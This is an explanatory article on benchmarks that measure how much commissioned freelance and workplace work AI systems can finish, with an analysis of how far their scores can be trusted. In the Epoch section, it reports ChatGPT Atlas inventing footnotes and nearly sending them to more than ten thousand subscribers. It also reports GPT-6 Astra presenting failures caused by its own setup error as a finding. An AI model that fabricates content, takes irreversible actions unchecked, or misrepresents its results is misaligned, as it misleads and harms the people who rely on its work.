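# Measuring how much real paid work AI can do from start to finish

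## What does it mean to measure the automation of paid work?

Measuring the automation of paid work means estimating how much of it an AI system could do, or already does. Researchers use three main methods. Some give an AI system work that a client or employer needed and check whether they would have accepted the result, some ask professionals to write tasks that resemble their own work and grade the AI on those, and some rate how far AI could affect each occupation on a list. These methods produce percentages of different things, so two results can differ widely without either being wrong, though legislators, employers and economists read them all as evidence about the future of jobs.

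The gap between scores on this kind of test and scores on academic tests is also wide. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives both figures as the model's best at any effort setting. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test made mostly from past freelance projects, the same model matched the professional's work on 20.8% of projects. The best published RLI score in July 2026 was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November it had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name at high effort.

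Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI uses the term for GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath result. Models that saturate a benchmark may still fail at plenty of work it doesn't cover.

### Tasks, projects, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work with a result that somebody can check, such as drawing a floor plan or answering a letter from the planning office. A project is a set of tasks that a client pays for as a whole. It begins with a brief, the client's written instructions, and ends with a deliverable, the finished files or product. A job is one person's position, including all its projects, meetings and responsibilities. An occupation is a class of similar jobs. The standard reference is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and abilities each involves.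 Its entry for architects describes them in general, so a particular architect may spend her week quite differently.

An architect who runs a small practice might spend Monday and Tuesday on a bathroom. The client has sent a scanned cadastral plan, site photos and measurements, and wants a dimensioned floor plan, some furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of the new room. This is a real brief from the RLI. On Wednesday she visits a building site where the contractor has found a pipe that isn't on any drawing. On Thursday she meets a couple who want a larger kitchen but disagree about the budget. On Friday she argues with the planning office, corrects a junior colleague's drawings and signs a set of drawings for which she is legally responsible.

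An AI system might do everything the bathroom project needs except get the dimensions right, leaving the client with a plan that no builder can use. If it has the same weakness in every project, it scores high on tasks completed and zero on projects completed. Scattered errors also reduce the number of completed projects. If a project has ten parts and the system has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With an 80% chance, the figure is 11%. Real failures probably cluster, since a project that is hard in one part is often hard in others, and clustering makes the loss smaller than this calculation suggests. A person who catches and repairs the one bad part can also turn a failed project into a usable one.

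Suppose instead that the system perfectly completes the bathroom project and every other project that arrives with a clear brief and all its files. The architect has handed over two days of her week, but she still does the work on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and the RLI covers little of it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) excluded projects that need interaction with the client, teamwork or physical labor, and they point out that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people on such work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even very high scores on tests like this would shift professionals toward delegating and checking work, and would not mean that their professions had been automated end to end.

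That argument is stronger for some workers than for others. The architect's job includes much besides projects, but a freelancer who makes renders from other people's plans does little except projects and finding clients. People can also lose their jobs when AI automates only part of the work. If five architects in a practice each hand over two days of work in five, three of them could do what remains, assuming that no new work comes in and that briefing the AI and checking its output take no time. But the practice may keep all five if cheaper drawings bring in more clients, and we can't tell from a test score which of these will happen.

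End-to-end automation means that an AI system takes a job from the client's instructions to the finished product with no human help. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker who still does or directs the job. The same output can fail as automation and succeed as augmentation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but every output would have needed rejection or revision if a colleague had submitted it. Such outputs might still be useful to a colleague as drafts.

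### Ability, use, worth and effects on workers

Most of the tests measure ability, meaning what an AI system produces when someone gives it the work under fixed conditions. A language model by itself only produces output in response to input. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, files, memory and repeated attempts. For its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran Claude Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. The first round of RLI tests had a one-hour limit, as Brand and Burnham report, and little of the relevant software. The effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. A weak setup can make a capable model look incapable, so a score applies to a specific combination of model, scaffold, budget and date.

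What people use AI for is a separate question from what work it can complete. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Yet in late 2025, the best agent on the RLI completed only 2.5% of projects. People evidently find uses for systems that can rarely finish a commission alone. AI may also be able to do work that nobody gives it, because the law requires a human signature or the firm has never tried. Records of use can show where people turn to AI and where they still hire someone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, compares what people ask of ChatGPT with what they ask of freelancers.

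Another question is whether AI is worth paying for. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines cost savings separately from the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The median RLI project cost $200 when done by a person. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If the AI spends all $150, an acceptable deliverable saves $50 on a $200 project and loses $50 on a $100 one, not counting the time spent checking it. Economists also estimate AI's value to its users. Stanford HAI puts the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the amount by which its value to users exceeds what they pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether workers' pay rose or fell.

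Displacement is a fall in workers' employment, hours or pay because AI does work that people used to be paid for. Researchers look for it in labor-market records, often using indirect measures such as job postings. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found that postings grew more slowly at companies whose share prices were more exposed to the use of AI agents. But postings only approximate hiring, and a company can post fewer jobs without dismissing anyone. AI can also affect workers before it is able to do their work, because an employer who expects it to take over junior work next year may stop recruiting juniors now.

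### Three families of measure

The first family uses work that somebody commissioned or needed. On the RLI, human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's own finished work, called the reference deliverable, and count the projects on which the AI's is acceptable by comparison. The RLI has 240 projects, drawn mainly from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and 230 of them are kept private for scoring. A score of 41.3% is therefore a share of this collection, not of all freelance work, and much less of jobs. The share also depends on whether it is measured in projects or in dollars. Manus, the leading agent in late 2025, completed 2.5% of projects, but these were cheaper than average and worth only $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

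Tests in the second family use tasks that professionals write to resemble their work, so no client needed the results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 such tasks across 44 occupations. Its main figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge rates the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An automated judge (an AI model) scores each answer against a rubric (a list of separate criteria). *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) instead derives more than 6,000 tasks from the government's O*NET lists and has experienced workers evaluate the AI's results. It includes only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so its success rates don't cover the rest of each occupation.

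The third family consists of exposure indices, which rate how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by replacing the worker or by helping. No AI system does any of the work being rated. Instead, raters, who may be people or AI models, read descriptions of tasks or abilities, usually from O*NET, and mark the ones that AI could affect. The total is everything on an occupation's list, and an economist can turn the ratings into a share of the whole workforce by weighting occupations by employment. This is the only family that routinely covers occupations such as roofing and nursing, but a rater's opinion about a task description is much weaker evidence than a completed piece of work, such as a floor plan that a client could open.

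| Family | Unit | Source of the work | Who judges | What a score of 50% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned or needed work | Usually a whole project | Clients and employers | People, usually against a professional's deliverable | On half the projects in the collection, a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable |
| Tasks written by professionals | One task | Experts who imitate their own work | Experts in the field, or an automated judge with a rubric | The AI's work equals or beats the professional's in half the comparisons, or meets half the criteria |
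| Exposure indices | An occupation, through its tasks or abilities | Descriptions, usually from O*NET | Human raters or an AI model | AI could affect half of what the occupation involves, by help or by replacement |

The scores in the last column can't be converted into one another. According to Brand and Burnham, the top score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval, for GPT-5.2 Pro, and 4% on the RLI, for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the difference is that a middling score means different things on different scales. If judges compared two equally good professionals and never called a tie, each would win half the time, so a win-or-tie rate of 50% would put an AI level with the professional. Ties raise that level point by half their share, so if a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would be 60%. On a rubric, a system could meet half the criteria on every task and still produce nothing that anyone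 would accept. A 50% automation rate on the RLI means that half of the deliverables would be acceptable, though someone would still have to identify which ones.

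## How much commissioned freelance work can AI finish by itself?

The best published estimate is still 41.3%, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. What we can conclude about freelance work from such scores depends on which projects the index includes. A good deal besides the models also changed between rounds of testing, which makes it harder to attribute differences in scores to the models.

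### Where the 240 projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues, who designed the index, started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They decided against O*NET because it describes an employee's continuing duties, and even its most detailed activities, such as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", are too general for sorting freelance projects. They removed the Upwork categories that wouldn't work as a standardized test, which left 43 by the paper's main count and 45 by its appendix, and advertised a job in each. The 358 freelancers they hired had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364 there. They bought finished work from these freelancers, along with the brief and input files, for an average of $41 a project.

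That brought in 550 projects, and several rounds of review cut the collection to 240. The paper lists 207 projects from the job advertisements, 33 that the researchers found online and used with their makers' permission, and 7 from outside Upwork's categories, including some custom work that the researchers commissioned. These add up to 247, presumably because a last round of cuts came afterwards. So most of the collection is work that a client paid for.

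Some exclusions raise the scores and others lower them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labor, a team or contact with the client. They also left out search engine optimization, because nobody can judge the results when the work is delivered, and most legal work, because the files contain personal information. They excluded testing a client's live website and anything an evaluator couldn't open in a web browser, such as a desktop program. Some of this work would be hard or impossible for an AI system working alone, so leaving it out raises the score.

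Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing for the opposite reason. AI systems could already do many of those projects in 2025, so including them would have revealed little about current systems. They also excluded copywriting and business writing. These exclusions make the score lower than it would be on Upwork as a whole. The collection probably also has too little software work, which is one of the things AI does best. The researchers compare their mix of work with Upwork's by counting categories, and they note that the actual jobs on the platform lean more toward software. They don't estimate the net effect of these differences, so 41.3% could be higher or lower than the share of all Upwork projects that the same system could finish.

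Much of the remaining work produces something that people have to look at or listen to, such as video and animation, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, games, audio, and architecture. Music composition alone makes up about 6%.

The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects are very large. The most expensive cost $22,500, or 16% of the collection's total value of $143,991, and the longest took 450 hours. To check that these lengths are typical, Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 completed jobs by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found a similar average length. For the projects in the collection, freelancers reported their own hours and prices, and some of the prices are estimates of what it would cost to make the work again. About 5% of the projects have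 no price. The researchers didn't adjust prices for inflation, although most of the projects they could date were less than five years old.

### The bathroom project, from brief to verdict

The bathroom in the architect's week is one part of a larger brief for an apartment. The client wants three bathroom designs, all with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position. Each design needs at least three rendered views, one of them from above, plus a board of material samples and the 3D source file. The client also wants six furniture layouts for the apartment, with dimensions in feet and inches, though the cadastral plan (an official property plan) supplied with the brief is metric. The designer has to pick one of the six as final and draw further plans for it, showing the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The last item is a clean, to-scale CAD tracing of the cadastral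 plan.

The researchers edited briefs like this one before giving them to AI systems. They organized every brief under the same three headings, for the work, the material provided and the deliverables, and kept the client's wording where they could. They replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They checked that the brief and files were complete and went back to the freelancer if something was missing. An AI system may therefore start with clearer instructions than the freelancer had. But it can't write to the client, as a freelancer presumably could, and the first-round prompt included an instruction not to ask questions.

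In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety showed three newer models' attempts at the project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface textures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best of the three.

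But even Fable 5's version wasn't good enough for a client to accept, and neither was its work on two other projects that the Center for AI Safety chose as examples. One client wanted a 3D model and renders of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone replacing the original emerald cut. Fable 5's ring was far better than the earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The other project was a 60-second animated ad for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at it in the first round. The newer models' animation was smoother and matched the voice better, but it still wasn't good enough to sell.

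### Failures, successes and earnings in 2025

The first round covered six AI systems. Mazeika and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations and sorted the problems into four kinds. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had files that were inconsistent with each other. The figures add up to more than 100% because a deliverable could have several problems.

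Some of the failures were glaring. One client who wanted eight minutes of video would have received eight seconds. Other submissions were drawings made of basic geometric shapes, or renders in which a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. Some came closer, such as web games that worked but looked amateurish. A person would have caught many of these mistakes by opening the file before sending it, and Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the systems' inability to check and correct their own work. Their breakdown covers the 2025 systems and may not describe later ones well.

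The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. AI systems made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voiceovers to intro and outro music. Manus produced two Halloween ads for Facebook using the client's recipe photos and coupon code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive data visualization, which needed only code. In most of these projects, the system could produce the whole deliverable as text or code, or with a single generative tool, without having to operate a CAD program or keep twenty drawings consistent.

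The table gives each system's result in projects and in dollars. The dollar figure is what the professionals had charged for the projects the AI completed.

| AI system, 2025 | Projects completed, of 240 | Automation rate | Value of those projects | Average per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | $172 |
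| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | $105 |

The six projects Manus completed were ordinary in price, averaging $287, which is more than the median of $200. Its share of the dollars was only 1.2% because a small number of expensive projects account for much of the money, and no system completed those.

The July announcement gives no dollar totals. If the projects Fable 5 completed had the same average price as those Manus completed, its 15.8% of projects would be worth about 7.6% of the total dollar value. The figure may well be higher, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in July didn't fall as projects got longer, and longer projects generally cost more.

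### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

After the first round, the record rose slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.17% in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work. Newer models didn't always do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below the Manus system of 2025. The record then jumped sharply twice, in July and November.

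The Scale Labs leaderboard publishes its scores without confidence intervals, so the last column below adds them. Every published score matches a whole number of projects out of 240, so the scores appear to include the ten public projects as well as the 230 private ones.

| Date | Model | Setup | Score | Projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | Its own agent software | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
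| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI with a critic, $50 limit | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic, $50 limit | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic, $150 limit | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's comparison | 20.8% | 50 | 16% to 26% |
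| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's comparison | 21.3% | 51 | 17% to 27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's comparison, high effort | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, sets Anthropic's three November figures side by side.

On July 6, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an earlier score for Fable 5 of 16.1%. The US government had restricted access to the model when only 218 of the 240 projects were ready to count, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so there was little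 reason to expect the score to change much.

Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 but later announced that it was available again. The Center for AI Safety's current figure for the model is 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The simplest explanation for the updated figure is that Fable 5 attempted the remaining 22 projects and completed three, a success rate of 14%, which is close to its rate on the other projects.

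### How precise is a score out of 240?

If the 240 projects were a random sample from a very large pool of similar ones, a different sample would have given Fable 5 a somewhat different score. The standard error of its 15.8% score is the square root of 0.158 × 0.842 / 240, or 2.4 percentage points. About two standard errors on each side gives a range of 11% to 20%. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small percentages and gives a range of 12% to 21%.

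On this evidence, the order of the systems in 2025 means very little, because Manus led by one project and all the systems completed between two and six. The July gap of five projects between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is also too small to rely on, and the two intervals overlap for most of their length. Because both models attempted the same projects, a project-by-project comparison could in principle be more precise than the intervals suggest. But even in the best case for Opus 4.8, where it completed everything GPT-5.5 did and five projects more, all five extra projects would go to the same model by chance one time in 16 if the two models were equally good.

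Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is more solid. Their intervals just touch, but if we treat their results as independent, two equally good models would differ by that much or more only about 1% of the time. Chance can't explain Fable 5.2's 48-project lead over Opus 5.5 in November, but it could explain Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra.

To separate systems that complete almost no projects, Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable, then turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They set the human professionals' score at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work at odds of about 1.8 to one. The order changed slightly under Elo, with ChatGPT agent moving from fifth by projects completed to third,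 which suggests that more of its failures were close to acceptable.

The intervals account only for chance in which projects are in the collection. They don't account for variation between attempts by the same system or any mistakes by the evaluators. They also can't correct for the exclusions, since adding another thousand animations and floor plans would narrow the intervals without making the collection more like Upwork.

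Outsiders can check little of this. Epoch AI reviews other organizations' benchmarks and can grade them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its page on the index has the label "Not enough info." Keeping 230 projects private makes outside review harder, but it also keeps the briefs and the professionals' work out of the data companies use to train new models.

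### How much of the rise comes from better models?

In the first round, a system could spend up to $30 on each project. None reached that limit, and the average cost was $2.34. They mostly submitted bad work early, although those that used Scale AI's desktop software also had a one-hour limit. The systems had tools for generating images, speech and video, and some could operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard.

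By July the Center for AI Safety had changed nearly all of this. Besides the 24-hour limit and the professional software, each system could use a powerful graphics processor for rendering and video. The budget rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5. The models also ran at high reasoning effort, which lets them reason for longer before acting.

The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work, because worker agents tend to overrate their own output. When the worker finishes a deliverable, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but gives no figure. Over a third of deliverables in 2025 were incomplete and more than a sixth had broken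 files. A second agent that opens every file should catch many of these problems. It would help less with a crude ring or an ugly animation, because judging those takes taste as well as diligence.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better working conditions, and the published results don't let us fully separate the two. The July announcement includes no results for an older model in the new setup or a new model in the old one. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is from 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two kinds of software. It completed four projects from a command line and two when it operated a desktop, but with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

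Still, the setup is unlikely to explain most of the rise from Opus 4.6, which completed 10 projects in the earlier setup, to Fable 5, which completed 38. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects in Claude Code with the same programs, time limit and critic as Fable 5. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but it also costs more for each unit of text it reads or writes, and the Center for AI Safety chose both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. So 18 of the 28 additional projects came between two models that worked under nearly the same conditions. The other 10 came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, when both the model and the setup changed. Even if the setup caused all 10, it would account for little more than a third of the gain. This split is approximate, because a stronger model may also make better use of 24 hours and a critic.

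The better setup makes it harder to estimate a trend from the scores. If the 2025 systems would have done better with more time, more software and a critic, then 2.5% was too low a starting point and the models improved less than the sixfold rise suggests. A client who only wants to know what AI could do in July 2026 can mostly ignore this problem, because the client can use the better setup too.

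The same caution applies to November, though a change in setup would have to be dramatic to account for such a large rise. The price did change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), which is less than the predecessor cost, so a fixed budget pays for more work and more rounds of revision. Hinchcliffe estimates that the top score has historically doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting that pace forward. A score of 41.3% can double only once more, to 82.6%.

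Retesting Opus 4.6 with the July software, budget and critic would do much to separate the effect of the model from that of the setup. But people would have to judge another 240 deliverables by hand, and Scale Labs lists the time and expense of this judging among the index's main limitations because it makes frequent tests of new agent software difficult.

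## How does AI do on other work that someone actually needed?

AI can now do most of the coding jobs in one collection of paid freelance work, but no model has met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Someone needed the work in these tests, as on the Remote Labor Index, but the tests differ in how hard the work is and who judges it. In an earlier test, OpenAI avoided the expense of human judges by choosing jobs that a program could check.

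### Software jobs that a program can check

OpenAI published that test, *SWE-Lancer*, in February 2025. Miserendino and colleagues built it from 1,488 jobs that Expensify, which makes expense-reporting software, had offered to freelancers through Upwork. The jobs paid $1 million in total, with individual payouts ranging from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

About half of the jobs test coding. The model receives the app's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change. An automated test then operates the app as a user would, repeating the steps that used to fail. Experienced engineers checked each test three times. The model earns the full price of the job if its change passes, and nothing otherwise. In the other half, the model reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and must pick the one the original manager chose. A correct pick also earns the full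 price, which overstates what the choice is worth, because most of that money was for writing the code.

The best model in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part of the collection. With the management tasks included, it earned $208,050 out of a possible $500,800. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on the coding jobs. OpenAI had revised the collection by then, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4.2%.

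SWE-Lancer is the easiest of these tests to repeat, and its results don't depend on an evaluator's taste. But a code change can pass the test and still be hard to maintain. All the jobs come from one company's app. The app's code and many of the freelancers' solutions are public, so later models may have seen some of the answers in training. The method also works only if someone can write a program in advance that recognizes a good result, which nobody knows how to do for an engagement ring or a bathroom.

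### Small jobs and a second attempt

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for Upwork, went back to using human judges in *UpBench*. They took 322 completed and paid jobs from Upwork's records. The jobs fall into eight categories, including software, translation, accounting, writing and engineering.

Yi and colleagues kept only fixed-price jobs with a single payment and clear requirements, and they describe the collection as simple. When Upwork announced the results in November 2025, it said that the jobs cost less than $500 each and that this kind of work accounts for less than 6% of client spending on the platform. AI systems should therefore do better on these jobs than on the Remote Labor Index, where the average project cost over $600.

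For each job, an expert freelancer writes 5 to 20 criteria and labels each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall (something to avoid). Some clients' instructions are almost criteria already, such as a job post that asked for six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters. A deliverable has to meet all the critical criteria to be acceptable. Freelancers then pass or fail the AI's work on each criterion and write down their reasons.

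The experts worked from the job post and its attachments. To protect privacy, Upwork didn't show them the messages between client and freelancer, or the work the freelancer had delivered. If a client explained in a message what she really wanted, it may be missing from the rubric. Unlike evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, the evaluators also can't compare the AI's work with a professional's. An AI system can therefore pass with work that meets every written requirement but that the client would have liked much less than the freelancer's.

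The agent can use the written reasons to revise its work in a second attempt. Upwork's announcement gives three examples of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate on data science and analytics jobs rose from 64% to 93%, GPT-5's on engineering and architecture jobs rose from 30% to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on sales and marketing jobs rose from 17% to 31%. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably do better on the first attempt.

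The gains are large, but there are several reasons to be careful with them. With 322 jobs in eight categories, the average category has only about 40, so a rise from 30% to 50% could be as few as eight jobs. Upwork picked the examples, and it earns money when clients hire people, so it has a commercial reason to publicize results in which AI needs human help. The agent might also have improved somewhat on a second attempt without any comments. And the comments it received were unusually good, because an expert had checked its work against each criterion in the same rubric that decides whether the job counts as complete. A real client is more likely to write that the report "doesn't feel right" without explaining why.

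Both collections consist of jobs that a person had already finished, so they can't show how often a newly hired person would fail. Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) gives a rough estimate. Toloka, which supplies data for training AI models, commissioned 94 tasks that resemble common freelance jobs, though no client needed the results. It hired Upwork freelancers to do each task, preferring the cheapest acceptable bidder, and paid a median of $50. Reviewers who didn't know who had done the work rated 53.2% of the freelancers' deliverables and 40.4% of ChatGPT agent's as good, meaning ready for a client.

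That is 50 good deliverables against 38, a gap that chance could explain. Toloka also had an interest in both doing badly, because it was testing its own service, in which people check and finish an AI's work. That service came first with 74.5%. A single reviewer judged each task, and hiring the cheapest bidder probably didn't bring in the best freelancers. Still, more than a fifth of the freelancers' deliverables needed substantial rework. Neither option is reliable for a client who hires on price, but the AI agent typically took about six minutes, compared with 35 hours for the freelancers, including the time to find them.

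### An employer tries AI on its own staff's work

A freelancer usually starts from a brief that a stranger can understand, but an employee's instructions may be a single line because she already knows the house style, where the files are and what her colleagues complained about last time. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), senior researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over to AI three pieces of work that staff had done. He judged each result by whether he would use it himself.

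| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's forecast for the end of 2026 | When he expects even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | Claude Code made a working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5's article had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
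| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Feedback helped less with the article than it did on UpBench. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over the two rounds, and Claude added the graphs and links that the first draft lacked. But new problems appeared, such as text in the wrong part of a graph, and much of the writing was still stilted or inaccurate. Comments probably help most when each fault is separate and easy to describe. In a long article, a writer has to make many small choices that depend on each other, and listing all the wrong ones can take longer than writing the article.

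The third task is tedious office work that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy and paste the document. ChatGPT Atlas got further, but its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and stepped in. Few tests include this kind of danger, because most end when the AI hands over its files, before anything reaches the public.

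Three tasks and one judge are very little evidence, and Ho chose work he expected to be hard for AI. He also spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, so his results are closer to what a busy employee would get than to the best the models could do.

Hong and colleagues expanded the exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports, published in October 2026. In the design that Mantell and Stewart describe, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, along with roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

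Epoch judges the models' work by the standard it applies to its staff. Each task has a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right, and a model's score is the share of those requirements that its work meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%, but neither could reliably produce work that Epoch would accept.

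Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. In research design, for example, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

In one task, a model had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial to find out whether a larger study is worth doing. GPT-6 Astra's experiment tested other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text these models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

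A mistake like this can spoil an otherwise sound experiment. Suppose that a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly if it had enough room, and that the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random. Its measured score would be about 62% (0.78 × 80%). In practice, the limit probably cuts off more runs on hard questions, because models write more on those, and the results would then look like a plausible finding about hard questions. A rubric would give credit for code that ran perfectly and charts that were clear, but a colleague who relied on the conclusion would be worse off than one who had no report. An experienced researcher who saw that more than a fifth of the answers were blank would suspect the setup first, raise the limit and run the experiment again.

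The graphic design failure was easier to see. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into its graph that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, the leading models were best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and weaker where they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with clearly defined work.

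Ho suggests two reasons for this pattern. AI companies can measure progress in coding but find it hard to say what makes one article better than another, which makes it harder to train a model to write well. Coding also pays better. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly half as much.

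Hong and colleagues also removed a task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task makes room for harder ones but lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks counted equally, the 65% average would have been about 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as it automates them, the average could stay level for years while AI takes over more of the work, and the list of removed tasks would then be a better record of automation than the score.

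*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models' general ability.

### How much can 11 tasks show?

Eleven tasks are enough to show that the leading models weren't ready to replace Epoch's staff in October, but too few to show how far off the models were. If none of 11 outputs is acceptable, the true success rate on similar tasks could be as high as 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, and a model with that success rate would fail 11 tasks in a row about 8% of the time. So its results on the two tests don't clearly conflict.

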